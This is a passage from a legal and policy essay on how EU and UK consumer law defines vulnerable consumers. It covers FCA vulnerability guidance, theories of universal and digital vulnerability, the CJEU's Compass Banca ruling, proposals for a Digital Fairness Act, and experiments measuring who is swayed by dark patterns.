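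The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, has worked this way for years. In the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), a vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk on which everyone has a place. Four drivers move a person along it:

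- **health**, such as cognitive impairment
- **life events**, such as new caring responsibilities
- **resilience**, meaning a low ability to cope with financial or emotional shocks
- **capability**, such as poor literacy or numeracy

By this measure, 53% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020, during the pandemic. A judge could not release half the population from their contracts, but the FCA can use so broad a measure because the consequence is much milder. It presumes only that these customers may have needs a firm should consider, not that they will come to harm. Firms should understand those needs, train their staff, design products and communications accordingly, and monitor the results. They need not follow every suggestion in the guidance, but they must meet the standard of fairness behind it.

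Since July 2023 they have also had to comply with the Consumer Duty, FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must include "appropriate friction", meaning steps that slow customers down enough to understand and assess their options. The coaching company is not a financial firm, but a similar rule might have made it send the accountant a summary and wait until morning, without any employee needing to know about her marriage.

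The FCA's reviews are the best available evidence of how such duties work. For *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), the FCA surveyed 725 firms and then asked 29 for details of how they monitored outcomes. In the survey, 88% reported full or strong action to train frontline staff and make sure employees understood their part in treating vulnerable customers well. But most of the 29 could not show that they monitored these customers' outcomes effectively or acted on them. They often measured their own processes instead, such as whether staff had handled a call correctly. The survey was voluntary and relied on firms' own accounts, so the review of the 29 firms deserves more weight.

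Deloitte's *Vulnerable customers what lies ahead* reports that 44% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had had a negative experience with a financial firm, against 33% of others. CMS's *FCA* (2025) reports that only four in ten had told their provider about their needs, but 58% of those who did said the firm acted to give them the support they needed. So a firm that waits for customers to speak up will miss most of them. The FCA lists using AI to spot possible signs of vulnerability as good practice, though a sales team might use the same flags.

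The FCA published a further review in July 2026, after surveying 38 firms. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that many firms, when asked how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, described how they identified those customers instead. Panayi, in *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review*, adds that some firms gave "simplistic or generic" descriptions of the customers a product was for. Firms apparently find it easier to identify vulnerable customers, or at least to describe how they do so, than to adapt products for them.

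The latest review, published on 23 November 2026, covered bereaved customers of investment firms. Bereavement is a useful test because firms do not have to infer it: a relative reports the death. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies failings in bereavement services* (2026) describes firms that went on charging for advice after the customer had died, sometimes until the family produced an original death certificate. Others stopped the charges promptly. The FCA examined records, procedures and 36 case summaries, and compared each firm's ten fastest cases with its ten slowest. It found unclear requests for information and unnecessary delays, similar to those the FCA (2026) says it found earlier at banks and insurers. It did not conclude that every firm was failing. The review shows how hard it is to get firms to change how they treat people in known difficulty. Because these were failures of service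 and did not involve manipulation, it leaves open whether the same procedures would stop a firm from exploiting such people.

The firms had recorded only about two complaints for every 100 bereavement cases in the year to April 2026. The FCA warned firms not to be reassured by the low figure, because people who are grieving and settling an estate may be reluctant to complain. In the 2025 survey, 79% of firms used complaints data to monitor how they treated vulnerable customers, making it the most common source of information. Fewer than half used feedback from those customers.

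## The view that every online consumer is vulnerable

The FCA's measure of vulnerability covered about half of UK adults, but some scholars think every consumer is vulnerable, at least online. They took the idea from a theory about why people need a state and added an argument about how online selling works.

### Fineman's theory of the human condition

In *The Vulnerable Subject*, the American legal scholar Martha Fineman (2008) argued that vulnerability is "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". Her reasoning starts from the body, which can change at any time through growth, illness, accident or age. In *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*, Fineman (2021) added that some of these changes are good, since someone whom nothing could affect would also be unable to learn.

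People depend on others all their lives because their bodies change. A baby depends on its parents, who depend on their employers, the health service and the banks. People acquire what Fineman calls resilience, the ability to adapt and recover, only through relationships and institutions like these. The law shapes those institutions, for example by defining what a family or a company is. Fineman concludes that the state is responsible for making them work justly, and that leaving them alone is also a choice.

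Fineman objects to calling old people, refugees or poor people "vulnerable populations" because the phrase implies that everyone else is invulnerable and makes invulnerability the standard for a full member of society. She suggests that officials who singled out groups such as the elderly during the Covid-19 pandemic may have led other people to feel free to ignore advice on masks and distancing. She accepts that some groups suffer discrimination and particular harms, and that the law should provide specific remedies for them, but she thinks "vulnerable" is the wrong word for setting them apart.

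Fineman also points out that legislators write laws around an imagined ordinary person, usually one who is independent and able to look after his own interests. The average consumer of EU law clearly resembles this person. But her theory attributes vulnerability to having a body, so it cannot show that an online shopper is more exposed than a customer at a market stall.

### How sellers can create vulnerability

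Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that every online consumer is vulnerable. They define people as vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent things that would undermine what matters to them. Online, the seller controls much of what a shopper might want to prevent. They call the result digital vulnerability, "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to imbalances of power.

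On this view, every online consumer is potentially vulnerable. Helberger and colleagues say that people are not all equally vulnerable, or vulnerable all the time. One shopper may be easily swayed by hearing what her friends bought and another by a large, bright button, while a third who knows how websites work may resist both. But a company can hold a persuasion profile of any consumer, which is a set of estimates of which kinds of influence work best on that person, and the profile puts the person at risk even before the company uses it.

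Helberger and colleagues also think that few consumers enter digital markets already vulnerable simply because of their personal characteristics, and that most become more vulnerable as they use digital services. The first claim is hard to accept, since a man with dementia is at a disadvantage from his first click. The second is the original part of the theory. Sellers create new weaknesses as well as finding existing ones, which is why Helberger and colleagues describe digital vulnerability as architectural, relational and data-driven.

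**Architectural** vulnerability comes from how companies design the settings in which people make choices. A supermarket that moves sweets nearer the till has to do so for every customer, but an app can show different versions to different customers at once, keep the one that sells more, and test again. Small developers can do this too, using ready-made tools such as Google's Firebase.

The marketing example is Facebook, which brought messaging, news, advertisers and shops into one service so that users seldom needed to leave. Helberger and colleagues compare this with what economists call a situational monopoly. A car company that presents its own insurance as the obvious choice may be able to overcharge because the buyer is not comparing it with other insurers' policies at that moment. Similarly, Facebook users could shop elsewhere but may never look.

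**Relational** vulnerability grows as a customer keeps dealing with the same company. Many health apps are free to use and charge for extra features, so they earn more from people who stay. Apple advises developers to "prepare for the long term" and quotes one who tries to build trust from the user's first session. If a woman logs her meals and runs in such an app for a year, the company learns when she tends to give up. It could use that knowledge to encourage her, or to offer her a premium plan on the evening she feels worst. Her trust is weak evidence that the company deserves it, because the company can test which designs make people trust it. Leaving also gets harder as she grows used to the app.

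**Data-driven** vulnerability comes from a lack of privacy. Helberger and colleagues illustrate it with the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, in which players walk around to collect creatures. Some creatures hatch from eggs that players carry for a set distance in incubators, and players can buy more incubators for a small sum. The game's developer, Niantic, collected each player's location and a detailed record of how they played. It could therefore change which creatures hatched, see how that affected incubator sales, and then announce a short event with the most popular creatures and a bulk discount.

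Helberger and colleagues reject giving extra protection only to sensitive data, such as health records, as a solution, though EU data protection law takes this approach. They think sorting data into sensitive and ordinary kinds repeats the mistake of sorting people into vulnerable and normal ones. The accountant's case supports them, because her searches for one-bedroom flats were ordinary data until someone combined them with her searches for family lawyers.

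The three examples show what companies can do and why it would be profitable, but not how many customers bought something they did not want. The best figure in the campaign for new rules does not measure this either. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a 2022 European Commission study that found that 97% of the most popular websites and apps used by EU consumers had at least one dark pattern, an interface design that pushes users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Nearly everyone is therefore exposed to dark patterns, but some people will be much easier to push than others.

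The accountant fits two of the three descriptions well, because someone designed the choice she faced and used data about her to do it. But her long relationships were with the companies that ran her search engine and social media, not with the coaching company. A law based on relational vulnerability would have to cover those companies as well as the seller.

### What the law would require of sellers

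Helberger and colleagues do not want to extend Article 5(3) of the UCPD to everyone, because it is an exception to the average consumer test and would become the rule if it covered every online shopper. They think a sale becomes unfair when a seller targets a potential weakness to distort the person's behaviour, and that vulnerability alone is not enough. They would therefore have the law focus more on when sellers use technology to exploit people and less on which people are weak.

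They also want the new rules to avoid the word "manipulation", because they define it as requiring intent. It took nearly a century, they write, for the control of selling practices to stop depending on the trader's fault, and they don't want to reverse that. The accountant may never be able to show that anyone intended to target her, so a rule that required intent might not protect her.

Instead they would build on the UCPD's existing standard of professional diligence. A company that makes customers dependent on it, or that knows far more about them than they know about it, would take on extra duties. BEUC proposes something similar in its 2026 checklist. It would redefine the average consumer to reflect every consumer's potential vulnerability online, and would make "fairness by design and by default" part of professional diligence. In practice, apps would not personalise what users see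 unless users asked for it, and companies would have to switch off addictive design features by default.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) go further in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief on the DSA Observatory's website. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks that their services create for society. According to the brief, three rounds of these assessments have mostly dealt with "bad actors" who post illegal material, and contain little about the platforms' own designs. Albert and colleagues want the Digital Fairness Act to ban "hostile and unfair design", meaning design that subjects users to the company's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. They also want a standard of "digital professional diligence", under which exploiting digital vulnerability would always be a breach, and a longer blacklist that protects adults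 as well as children.

The ban on hostile design is the vaguest of these proposals. Every shop arranges its goods in its own interest, and an online bookshop that lists its best-selling titles first does not oppress anybody. A court would need a way to tell when self-interest becomes hostility, and the only test the brief offers is the loss of autonomy. The blacklist would be much easier to apply. Helberger and colleagues suggest adding to it, for example, using psychological profiles to pressure people emotionally into buying, and methods that discourage customers from moving their data to another service.

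These proposals have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2022 article grew partly out of a report that BEUC commissioned, and Sax and Helberger co-wrote both the article and the brief.

### Who has to prove what

In most disputes, the side that makes an accusation has to prove it. The accountant would find that nearly impossible because she remembers an advert and a chatbot, while the company and its advertising platform have records of the segment she was in, the messages they tested and why she saw this one at 12.40. The brief quotes a 2024 proposal to address this. The consumer or the authority would first point to something that suggests an unfair practice, and the trader would then have to give a meaningful explanation and disclose the relevant evidence. BEUC's similar version starts when consumers signal potential misconduct.

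In the accountant's case, it might be enough to show that a campaign for "fresh start" coaching reached mostly newly separated people, mostly after midnight. The company would then have to explain why. If its software had learned to target them at that hour, the company would at least have to say so and produce its test results.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, told the Commission that reversing the burden of proof would encourage "defensive over-compliance", and that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards. The first complaint has some force against the brief's final list of demands, which leaves out the first step and would simply require traders to show that their designs do not exploit vulnerability. A florist who rents an online shop from a software company could not prove that, and might not know which tests the software company runs.

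This objection is weaker against the two-step version, which resembles rules the EU has already adopted elsewhere. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* compares the idea with the new Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier for an injured person to prove a claim when the evidence is technically or scientifically complex.

### If everyone is vulnerable

The main objection is that a term that applies to everyone no longer distinguishes anyone. Helberger and colleagues report several versions of it. The political theorist Alyson Cole argues that such a broad concept obscures the needs of particular groups. The legal scholar Norbert Reich wanted to keep vulnerability separate from ordinary consumer weakness so that the term would not become too broad. Others object that the universal view keeps the old division between vulnerable and invulnerable people and only moves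 everyone to the vulnerable side.

The view also raises a practical problem. Kohn, in *Vulnerability Theory and the Role of Government*, notes that Fineman's theory does not indicate how to divide resources among vulnerable people, although Kohn thinks it may still be useful in designing social policy. Knowing that all the victims are vulnerable does not help a consumer authority with twelve investigators choose between pursuing a campaign that cost thousands of people €30 each and one that took the savings of forty people with dementia.

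Holders of the universal view reply that the concept is meant to regulate sellers, not to rank consumers. Under food hygiene law, an inspector who finds rats in a kitchen closes it without asking which diners would get sickest. Similarly, a rule against using psychological profiles to pressure buyers can protect both an accountant and a man with dementia without comparing their vulnerability.

This is a good answer for prohibitions, but it does not help the authority decide which case to take first, or help a court decide how serious a breach was. The campaigners seem to accept this. BEUC's *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for the DFA to protect everyone, whatever their age, but still names children, older people and people with disabilities as vulnerable groups. The Commission's proposed DFA also retains a separate test for vulnerable consumers.

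Brazilian law treats every consumer as vulnerable but also considers individual circumstances. Article 4 of the 1990 Consumer Defence Code recognises consumer vulnerability as a principle of national consumer policy. The principle applies in shops and online, and consumers do not have to prove a weakness to rely on it. It also justifies the Code's rule that a judge may reverse the burden of proof in a consumer's favour, but only if the claim is plausible or the consumer is poorly placed to prove it.

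The Code still mentions particular weaknesses. Article 39 forbids traders to push products on people by exploiting weakness or ignorance connected with their age, health, knowledge or social condition. Brazilian judges then began to call some consumers "hypervulnerable". In a 2007 case, the Superior Court of Justice held that food labels saying "contains gluten" also had to warn that gluten harms people with coeliac disease. The court required the warning to protect that minority, although most shoppers did not need it.

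Brazilian law therefore answers the objection by using two terms where EU law uses one. It treats every consumer as vulnerable and some as hypervulnerable. Calling everyone vulnerable does not leave people with coeliac disease unprotected, but judges still have to decide who is hypervulnerable. They face much the same questions about groups and circumstances as European judges do under Article 5(3). However, a Brazilian consumer who does not qualify as hypervulnerable still counts as the weaker party, whereas a European consumer who does not qualify as vulnerable is presumed to be well informed, observant and circumspect.

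### Whether the idea only makes markets work better

A critic on the left thinks the universal view does not go far enough. In an essay on the website Transformative Private Law, written while the Commission was reviewing its consumer laws, the critic observes that the Commission treats lost autonomy and mental strain as problems mainly because they damage competition, price transparency and trust in the market. On that reasoning, protecting consumers from manipulation only makes the same economy work better, and companies could go on collecting data about people's lives and making money from it, as long as they did so fairly. The critic doubts that this achieves much social justice, and fears that the concept of universal vulnerability will "further entrench existing market structures".

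The essay looks for a solution in the work of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a decision by how well it suits its setting rather than by comparison with perfect calculation. The essay expresses the hope that a consumer law built on this approach could also take account of a person's relationships and dependencies, but it does not specify what such a law would contain.

The criticism fits the Commission better than it fits Helberger and colleagues, who want to abolish data monopolies and make it easier for people to leave a service. They also worry about how political campaigns, employers and governments use consumer data outside the market. They attribute the narrow focus to EU law, which gives the EU the power to regulate the market but no general power to regulate society. A proposal about digital vulnerability therefore has to be framed as a market measure to become EU law.

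## The view that the law should regulate sales practices and leave the definition alone

Helberger and colleagues call every online shopper vulnerable, but most of the rules they propose govern what sellers may do. Other scholars and policy researchers think legislators can deal with manipulative selling directly, without redefining the vulnerable consumer, and some think a new definition would do harm. Some in this group want many new rules for sellers, whereas the trade associations that share their doubts about the definition would mostly prefer to keep the law as it is.

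### Objections to personalised vulnerability

Catalina Goanta, who teaches private law and technology at Utrecht University, accepts much of the case for digital vulnerability in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* (2026). Goanta agrees that even a well-educated shopper who does the research is no match for a large platform. But platforms tailor their influence to each person, so legal protection that depends on how exposed each person is becomes personal too, and Goanta does not think the law is ready for that.

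Goanta's first worry is that attention to individual cases will crowd out the rules made for children, people with poor digital skills and people with addictions, who will always need extra protection: "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable". This is a good objection to the universal view. It is weaker against the situational approach, under which anyone can be vulnerable but a court still has to find that a particular person was.

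The objection about legal certainty is harder to answer. Goanta argues that if a seller's duties vary from one customer to the next, based on an assessment that neither can see, neither can know what the seller must do. Lower courts in 27 member states would make these assessments, and Goanta expects them to disagree. Goanta accepts flexibility in principle, and points out that Roman law used good faith, as German law still does, to correct unfair results without rewriting the whole legal system.

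Goanta also doubts that the assessments would be accurate. Software has become measurably better at recognising speech and content, but Goanta thinks its predictions of how people will behave are still too poor to justify legal consequences for individuals. This is a strong reason not to let a platform's profile decide who gets protection, but it matters less if a judge uses the profile only as evidence about the seller. If the coaching company's software had tagged the accountant as newly separated, the tag would show what the company's system was acting on, whether or not the tag was accurate.

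The last objection is that lawyers have become too interested in technology. Influencers can sell without profiling their followers or using a clever interface, because they hide that a brand is paying them and their followers feel they know them. Goanta is right that much online selling still depends on old-fashioned lying, though supporters of the situational approach can fairly say that a follower's trust in an influencer is the kind of relationship they want courts to consider.

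An essay on the website Transformative Private Law, which also published the left-wing criticism of the universal view, objects to the word "vulnerability" itself. The essayist counts 25 mentions of it in the EU's AI Act and finds no common logic behind them. Researchers in migration studies, gender studies and humanitarian law have stretched the word to cover nearly every kind of disadvantage, and the essayist expects the same in consumer law unless someone defines it more precisely. The essayist argues that vulnerability works badly as the only test of which groups deserve more protection, because it does not distinguish degrees of exposure. Zard's levels were meant to distinguish those degrees, but they don't yet do so because they have no weights.

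The essayist would still use the concept in debates about the purpose of consumer law. The concept draws attention to differences between consumers and to harms, such as lost privacy, that lawyers tend to miss if they think only about missing information and unequal bargaining power.

### *Compass Banca*: a loan with insurance on the side

Supporters of this view base much of their confidence in the existing law on one judgment, which concerned the Italian bank Compass Banca. The bank gave customers who were signing for a personal loan a second, optional contract for insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. But the Italian Competition Authority thought the bank had framed the two contracts so that customers widely took them for a single, inseparable offer.

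The authority wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered that disproportionate and proposed other commitments, which the authority found insufficient. On 27 November 2019 the authority ruled that the practice was aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million. In judging how serious the breach was, it stressed that people who ask for a loan typically need money quickly.

The bank lost its first appeal in 2021 and then appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which sent five questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the most general question was about the average consumer, whom the Italian judges equated with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The judges asked whether the concept should now include "bounded rationality", the finding that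 people often make seemingly irrational choices, and whether modern markets therefore called for more protection.

The Court answered on 14 November 2024 without mentioning *homo economicus*. Its Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had already written that the average consumer was never *homo economicus*. He reasoned that if people always decided rationally, the law would not need to protect their behaviour from distortion.

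The Court reached a similar result by interpreting each part of the definition. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not the facts of the particular deal, so a trader who leaves out something important can still mislead her. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer need not be perfectly attentive. The Court cited its earlier rulings that attention varies with the type of product, and that a trader who supplies all the required information can still mislead people by overemphasizing some of it. It concluded that the definition allows for cognitive biases.

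It added that a practice is not unfair merely because it might trigger a bias. Someone must establish that "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation" the practice would materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour. If psychologists showed that most people anchor on the first price they see, an authority could not rely on that alone to condemn a furniture shop for putting its most expensive sofa by the door. It would have to show that this shop's display was likely to change what a reasonably careful customer bought.

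The Court also did not rule that the bank's method is always unfair. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a comment on a blog about European consumer law, the Court found that offering the loan and the insurance together is not on the UCPD's exhaustive blacklist. Nor is it aggressive in itself, because framing does not as such involve pressure, even if it is likely to create a bias. It could still be misleading if it left customers with the impression that they could not have the loan without the insurance. The bank says it told them otherwise, and the Court left the assessment to the national judges. It did mention some relevant facts: loan applicants are normally in need, the contracts were complex, the two offers came together, and customers had little time to decide.

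On the seven-day gap, the Court held that the UCPD does not allow authorities to impose a general waiting period on traders as a precaution. An authority may order one after finding a particular trader's practice unfair, unless an equally effective measure would interfere less with the business. So an authority could not use the directive to make every coaching company wait until morning before taking an order, although it could require this of a company whose practice it had already found unfair.

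The ruling helps the accountant because the Court openly accepted that the average consumer can have poor judgement in some situations. But the Court also confirmed that an offer can exploit a bias without the pressure that makes a practice aggressive, which hurts her case because her chatbot was polite. She would probably have to argue that the company misled her, perhaps by not telling her how it had chosen her, and a court might not accept that.

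### Why CERRE and Goanta think the ruling is enough

The Brussels think tank CERRE drew on the ruling in its February 2026 report by Christoph Busch, Amelia Fletcher and Michèle Ledger. Six member organisations supported the project or gave input: Apple, CnaM, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok. The report describes the work as academically independent and says the members bear no responsibility for it. Most of them make money from online sales, games or advertising, so they have an interest in how the EU defines a consumer. But some of the recommendations would be unwelcome to such companies, which is a reason to take the rest seriously.

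Busch, Fletcher and Ledger see no need to revise the average consumer test fundamentally. They agree that it is increasingly difficult to divide people into average and vulnerable consumers online, since even a healthy, sceptical adult faces sellers who know far more than she does. But they think calling everyone vulnerable would make the concept "legally irrelevant". They want courts to consider the situation and the system the seller has built when applying the test. The DFA's recitals could then codify the recent case law.

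In the accountant's case, a judge following this advice would consider how a reasonably careful person would be likely to respond to an advert chosen in this way and shown at that hour. He would take account of the circumstances that situational scholars care about as part of this ordinary test, without first looking for a group to put her in. That avoids stigma, and the court does not have to decide whether a separated accountant is infirm or credulous.

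CERRE would, however, codify the Commission's flexible reading of vulnerability, under which the list in Article 5(3) is open, while keeping special protection for minors. It would also have courts consider how the seller designed its product when they decide whether it showed professional diligence. A company that told its software to maximise sales and never checked how it did so would then have to account for that. CERRE prefers this to a separate duty of "fairness by design", which it thinks would be too vague to enforce.

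Goanta reaches a similar conclusion, describing *Compass Banca* as perhaps the more practical starting point because it lowers the level of diligence expected of the average consumer. This is a generous reading of the judgment. *Who is the average consumer?* notes that some people think the Court said nothing new, since EU law never assumed perfect rationality, while others may celebrate a victory for behavioural economics. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves of the judgment and thinks it allows courts to change how they construct the model. But the Court also repeated that a practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only a "very credulous or naïve consumer", a passage that Luzak (2025), in *European "consumer" notion*, found reassuring.

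### What the Court left undone

Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling "a very cautious adaptation" and think the threshold for proving that a bias made a practice unfair is rather high. The Court also passed over the Italian judges' suggestion that consumers need greater protection in modern markets, and it did not consider whether vulnerability might be a universal condition. The last omission matters most for the accountant. Some scholars think the average consumer test is inadequate for online systems designed to infer people's weaknesses, amplify them or create new ones. The Court had little occasion to deal with such systems in a dispute about two paper contracts at a bank.

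The Court also did not explain how an authority should "duly establish" that a bias distorted behaviour. A judge in one country might want an experiment with real loan applicants, while a judge in another might be satisfied with common sense. Hinrichs and De Hert think diverging rulings are likely, which is a problem for anyone who defends the existing definition as predictable. In January 2025 Luzak wrote that lawyers would need to follow carefully how national courts applied the judgment. Almost a year later, Hinrichs and De Hert were still unsure whether a common understanding would emerge.

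The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets welcomes the judgment but does not think it goes far enough, according to the legal publication Conventus Law. It wants legislators to write into the definition that consumers have "limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often rely on mental shortcuts. An authority can now use behavioural evidence to challenge the presumption that a shopper was observant and circumspect. Under the Dutch wording, the law would presume from the start that she had limited time and was using mental shortcuts.

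### The industry's case

Trade associations have taken up some of these arguments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, held a round table in Brussels on 9 September 2026 on consumer vulnerability and the coming Digital Fairness Act. Its published account, *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), warns against a more "dynamic" definition of vulnerability. It argues that to find out whether a customer is vulnerable at a given moment, a company would have to collect or infer more about her, possibly including her health or sexual orientation, even though EU data protection law requires companies to collect as little as they need. The association adds that existing EU rules already protect consumers robustly.

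CCIA represents companies that would have to comply with any new rules, and the host itself wrote the account of what participants thought. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which is also funded by companies, makes nearly the same privacy argument.

The argument identifies a real risk, but legislators can deal with it directly. The proposed DFA would restrict advertising and pricing based on profiling in certain cases. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the articles on advertising and pricing both state that traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. The restrictions that protect minors and vulnerable consumers would apply only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is one of them. That removes most of the privacy objection, but a company that avoids finding out whether its customers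 are minors or vulnerable may also avoid those restrictions.

### How a ban on a practice works

If legislators leave the definition alone, the obvious way to deal with new selling methods is to ban them by name. For a practice on the UCPD's blacklist, an authority only has to show that the trader used it, and does not have to assess professional diligence or the average consumer's likely reaction.

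Several of the listed practices would work on almost anybody. A trader may not give customers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they have signed. A salesman who calls at someone's home may not ignore a request to leave, and a trader may not tell a customer that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless she buys. These bans apply whoever the customer is, so a court does not have to decide whether she was vulnerable. The directive's preamble, quoted in the CJEU's *Sentenza della Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea* (2024), gives greater legal certainty as the reason for having a list.

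A pending case about Facebook shows both the appeal and the limits of this method. The blacklist forbids traders to describe a product as free if the consumer has to pay for it. In February 2015 Facebook told users on its registration page that the service "is and remains free". The German federation of consumer organisations challenged the statement because users hand over personal data and agree to its commercial use. The German courts dismissed the claim, holding that the ban covers only financial costs. The federation's appeal led to a reference to the Court of Justice.

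On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court to side with the federation, according to the CJEU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). In her opinion, users pay when they give a company data for commercial use, unless the company processes the data only to provide the service or comply with the law. She says the data have economic value because they bring in the advertising revenue that finances the service. She also points out that other EU laws already recognise contracts in which people exchange data for digital services. The Court has not yet ruled.

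Nobody in this dispute has to work out how observant Facebook's users were, and if the Court agrees with Medina, the answer will apply to any trader who makes the same claim about a similar service. But a ban is certain only for the cases its drafters had in mind, and lawyers are still arguing about the word "free" more than eleven years after the page appeared.

Lists also go out of date. The UCPD's list can change only if legislators revise the directive, whereas the DFA would let the Commission add deceptive designs itself. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) supports this and proposes extending the power to the whole blacklist, because traders invent unfair methods offline too. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that legislators cannot delegate the essential elements of a law, so a trader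 facing a new outright ban could argue that only Parliament and Council may impose one.

### Offers that only one person sees

Bans work best on practices that look the same to everyone. An inspector can open a shopping site, find a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads, and record it. The accountant, by contrast, saw an advert, a friendly chatbot, accurate answers and a payment plan, all lawful and common. Any objection to the sale depends on what the system had inferred about her, which did not appear on the screen. An inspector visiting the same site from an office the next morning would probably see a different advert.

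Software that writes a new message for each customer makes this worse, because a list of forbidden buttons or phrases can hardly keep up with it. A system that avoids the listed designs but learns from its sales will tend to settle on whichever unlisted design sells best, even if no one intends to evade the law.

The obvious remedy is to ban the method instead of its appearance. CERRE recommends banning personalised advertising that exploits a consumer's specific vulnerabilities, including temporary and situational ones, and gives emotional targeting as an example. Such a ban might well cover the midnight advert, but it goes further than the Commission's proposal. The preferred option in the DFA's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog could not find one in the article on personalised advertising.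 The Commission did reword the vulnerability test to include grave personal circumstances, which Sibony and colleagues consider a useful clarification.

Supporters of the situational approach can reply that a court could not apply CERRE's ban without deciding what a situational vulnerability is, so the ban would still require the definition that the ban's supporters hoped to avoid. Keeping the average consumer does not avoid the question either, because under *Compass Banca* national judges must consider the circumstances of the case. Those circumstances were easy to handle at the bank, where judges could imagine an average loan applicant because practically every applicant needed money and had two contracts to sign. It is much harder to imagine the average recipient of an offer that a system composed for one person.

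Supporters of a test based on personal circumstances need not oppose bans. The blacklist of prohibited practices has always existed alongside a general test for practices it leaves out, and a circumstances test could likewise cover personalised offers that are not on the list.

Defenders of bans could try to avoid defining vulnerability by listing the inferences that sellers may not use, such as that a customer has recently separated, been bereaved or lost a job. Companies would find such a rule fairly easy to follow, and it would have protected the accountant. But it would replace a list of groups with a list of circumstances, which would also leave out some vulnerable people, such as the man whose taxi app can detect that his phone battery is almost empty.

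## Do group labels predict who is swayed?

Legislators can protect many victims of manipulative design by naming a few groups in law, but only if age, disability, income or education predicts who gives in to it. If these traits predict little, any list will leave out most victims.

Dark patterns had affected nine out of ten consumers in a survey of more than 35,000 people in 20 countries, according to the OECD's *Stronger consumer protections needed to address current and emerging harms* (2024). But a shopper can see a countdown timer and ignore it. To find out who gives in, researchers show some people a dark pattern and others a plain version of the same offer, then compare what they do.

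### Education and income

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran this kind of experiment on large samples of American adults. They told participants that a company had automatically signed them up for identity theft protection. After six free months, the company would send monthly bills to an address it had worked out from their zip code and internet connection, unless they refused the service. Participants who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to end up with the service as those who saw a plain choice, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely.

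Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns than well-educated ones. Deceptive Design's *Harm to groups in society* gives the number of participants as 3,932. This is good evidence that a broad social label can predict who gives in, but Article 5(3) of the UCPD does not list education.

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, expected to find something similar in the UK. They built a website for an invented investment product called BeanStocks and recruited 2,500 people through Prolific, a platform that finds participants for researchers. They said that the task was to evaluate the website. When the participants had finished, a pop-up offered them a chance to invest at least £10. Some saw a neutral offer with a green button to proceed to payment and a red one to reject. Others saw one of three dark patterns:

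- **False hierarchy**, in which the reject button was pale grey and easy to overlook.
- **Roach motel**, two screens in a row that offered only "accept" or "more information".
- **Confirm shaming**, wording meant to make people feel bad about refusing.

Anyone who accepted went on to a realistic payment page and could choose an amount or cancel. Only then did the researchers reveal that the product did not exist. They dropped a fourth dark pattern because of a technical fault. Zac and colleagues report these results for the rest:

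| Offer | Participants | Accepted at the first click | Chose an amount to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 443 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| False hierarchy | 457 | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Roach motel | 439 | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Confirm shaming | 451 | 55.4% | 11.3% |

All three designs raised acceptance at the first click, but at the payment stage only false hierarchy still had a clear effect, nearly doubling the share of people who chose an amount. Most people who had clicked "accept" stopped when they had to pay. Zac and colleagues infer that dark patterns are most dangerous where a company already holds the customer's payment details and a single click completes the sale.

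The experiment found no significant sign that income or education changed how well the designs worked. Financial knowledge gave no protection either, and in some analyses it was associated with a slightly stronger effect at the payment stage, perhaps because people who like investing found the product more attractive. The accountant would probably score well on all three, but none of them helped in this experiment.

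The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. The Americans had to opt out of a service, whereas the British participants had to opt in and then face a payment page. Zac and colleagues point out that the Americans hardly reacted to the price, which suggests that many did not believe they would ever pay. Refusing the American service may also have required more careful reading, which is harder for people with less schooling, whereas a pale grey button is less noticeable to everyone.

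Other research is also split. Zac and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which less educated people were more susceptible, and a 2020 study that found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns. The 2020 result is weaker evidence about who is swayed, because people who spot a dark pattern don't necessarily resist it.

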